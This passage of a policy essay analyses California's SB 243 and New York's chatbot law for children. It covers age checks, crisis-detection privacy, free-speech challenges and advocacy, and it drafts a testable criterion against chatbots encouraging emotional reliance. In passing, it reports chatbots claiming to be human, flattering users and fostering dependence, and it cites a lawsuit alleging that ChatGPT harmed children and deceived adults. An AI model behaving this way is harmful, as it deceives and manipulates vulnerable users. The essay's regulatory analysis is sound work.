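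Applying either law's protections only to children requires finding out which users are children, which affects adults too. California lets companies rely on an age bracket that a phone or computer sends to an app. Where that does not work, as often happens in a web browser, Eichen and Leong expect companies to follow regulations proposed under another state law. These would allow facial analysis, identity documents, or cryptographic checks that reveal only whether the user is a minor. A company can avoid checking ages by applying the children's protections to everybody, but adults would then have to use a chatbot designed for children.

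New York requires companies to offer more than one method of checking age, including one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the information afterwards unless another law requires them to keep it. These are sensible limits, although outsiders will have trouble confirming that a company has deleted a face scan.

Crisis protection intrudes on privacy in a different way. To warn a parent about a child at risk, a company has to analyse what the child writes. In some cases, California also requires the company to keep conversations that show serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. These records may help a family that wants to know what happened. But a teenager who knows that a parent might get a warning may stop confiding in anything that could help. California requires companies to tell children with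 linked accounts about possible warnings, and lets companies withhold a warning that could put the child in serious danger.

In *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, written for a technology trade association, Sepe (2026) argues that New York's definitions are vague and would discourage useful products, and that they should cover children under 13 instead of everyone under 18. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier draft would cover tutoring and reading tools. The final exemptions only partly address this objection, because a homework assistant that can discuss any subject is still covered.

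The constitutional objection to these laws is that they restrict speech. The staff of California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, relying on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, replied that an AI system operating on its own has no free-speech rights. They also noted that a Florida judge had rejected a free-speech defence by Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, and let a bereaved family's case proceed. The case later settled, so it gives other courts little guidance.

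The staff also acknowledged arguments for protecting AI speech. Sunstein himself accepts that restricting it can violate people's rights, and users may have a right to receive information. Other scholars think that a model's output may deserve protection when a small group has carefully shaped it to express their views. A detailed behaviour document could help a developer make that argument. The clauses on self-harm and sexual abuse look easiest to defend in court, while New York's ban on anything framed as a chatbot's personal opinion looks much harder to defend. A legislature that wants its law to survive should write such clauses narrowly. Both laws allow a court to strike down one part and keep the rest.

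States are already suing over the same behaviour without relying on these laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their general consumer-protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

### Three clauses put to the test

The table judges three of California's clauses as testable criteria. The last column predicts how far graders would agree.

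| Clause | Situation | Observable breach | Threshold | Likely agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis response | Partly described | A missing referral, but not a missed warning | None | High on referrals, lower on hints of danger |
| Claiming to be human | Any conversation with a child | The claim is in the transcript | None | High, except in role-play |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | Not described | Unclear | None | Low |

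The crisis clause requires "a clear referral" to a crisis service, which a tester can easily check for. SB 243 describes the situation to test, in which a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The duty to warn a parent or offer a direct line to a crisis service is weaker, because it starts only when the company "determines" that the threat is credible and imminent. A company with a poor detection system would identify fewer such threats, so the duty would apply less often. Fixing this would require a set of conversations that clinicians agree show imminent danger, and a limit on how many the system may miss.

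The clause on claiming to be human is the best of the three. If a child asks "Are you a real person?" and the chatbot answers yes, hardly anyone would dispute that it broke the rule. The clause also covers claims to be capable of emotion, so graders might disagree about "I'm so happy for you". New York's version causes more problems because it includes fictional characters. If a pupil asked a chatbot to play Cleopatra for a history lesson, the chatbot could violate the clause even though the pupil knew they were talking to a chatbot.

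The clause on emotional reliance is the weakest. One grader might read "I'm always here if you want to talk" as ordinary kindness, and another might read it as an invitation to dependence. Under the law, chatbots should also support a child in a crisis, so the company cannot simply forbid comforting words. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by ABC News, similarly asked of New York's law "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

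### Redrafting the weakest clause

This version is invented:

When a child says that they are upset and would rather talk to the chatbot than to anyone else, the reply addresses what the child said and suggests a suitable person or helpline. It does not present the chatbot as better than people or as a replacement for them, and does not ask the child to keep coming back to it for comfort. If the child has said that someone is hurting them, the reply must not suggest that person.

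Because the chatbot must respond to what the child said, a company can't comply by giving a canned referral. The last sentence is for children whose parents are the danger, since "talk to your mum or dad" could be terrible advice.

Testers could hold the conversations through accounts set to a child's age, using messages based on what young people have written. If the limit on failures were 1%, as for unreadable medicine labels, the chatbot would have to complete 299 conversations without a failure. A panel that included older teenagers could settle disagreements between graders.

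The redraft loses a good deal because it covers only one moment in one kind of conversation. A child can grow dependent on a chatbot over months without the chatbot giving any reply that a grader would fail. A witty chatbot that never gets tired or cross might become a lonely child's only confidant even if it mentions the school counsellor as required. A company could also train its model to handle this one situation and change nothing else.

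The broad clause should therefore stay as the legal duty, with the narrow criterion as one way to prove a breach. California's limits on time and memory already address some of the slower harm. Companies could also publish the share of children's accounts that reach the two-hour limit each day, which would at least show whether heavy use was growing.

New York's attorney general can make rules under the law and so could adopt a criterion like this one. The route in California is less direct, because the final law drops the June requirement for its attorney general to write audit regulations. Companies there must cite the public benchmarks they consulted for their risk assessments. If a community published a good test, companies could cite it, and auditors would have reason to ask why a company had not used it.

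### Who spoke for the children

Parents supplied much of the evidence and political pressure behind these laws. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Assembly member Alex Bores cited Adam Raine's death when the New York bill passed. But legislators, officials and professional advocates did most of the drafting. Common Sense Media was involved in the vetoed bill, the ballot measure and the New York law, and bereaved parents had no formal power to reject a compromise it made on children's behalf.

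Other groups could at least disagree in public once the matter reached the legislature. Parent Collective, for example, refused to support the California bill without changes, while Mothers Against Media Addiction supported it. Neither group could block the bill, but both had a role in the hearings, which they had not had in the private negotiations between Common Sense Media and OpenAI.

Young people were much less involved. The California committee's list of supporters contains schools, parents' groups and policy organisations. The closest to a youth organisation is Encode, which began as a student group. The Young People's Alliance endorsed New York's bill in the sponsor's press release, but that doesn't show that it helped write the bill. California's law requires companies to test whether children can find and use the safety controls, but not to ask children what the chatbot should do,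 and even consulting a child-safety organisation is optional.

This is a serious omission, because teenagers know things their parents don't. The committee cites a report that about half of teenagers use companion chatbots and 11% do so daily. A 16-year-old could tell a drafter which phrases feel like pressure to stay, when users start to just click reminders away, and what a warning to a parent might do in a home where it isn't safe to be gay.

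A fair argument against leaving the decision to young users is that they may vote to keep a harmful feature they enjoy. The committee cites a study in which people came to trust flattering AI more, even as it made them less willing to repair their relationships. This is a reason to deny young users a veto over safety rules, but they could still write test conversations and challenge draft rules.

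The best defence of how California's law came about is that the process produced a law, since even a perfect draft protects nobody unless it is enacted. Common Sense Media's stricter bill was vetoed, while the compromise passed the Senate with no votes against it and a leading developer supported it. People who understood legislation turned parents' accounts into clauses that prosecutors can use, which most bereaved families could not have done alone.

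New York's law weakens the part of this defence that concerns OpenAI. Legislators there passed a stricter list of prohibitions over strong industry opposition and without a developer as co-author. The two states differ politically, and New York's law may prove harder to enforce or defend in court, so its passage doesn't show that California could have done the same. But it suggests that safety groups in California had more bargaining power than the January merger reflected. They could have used some of it to keep the rule that auditors must test what the chatbot says.
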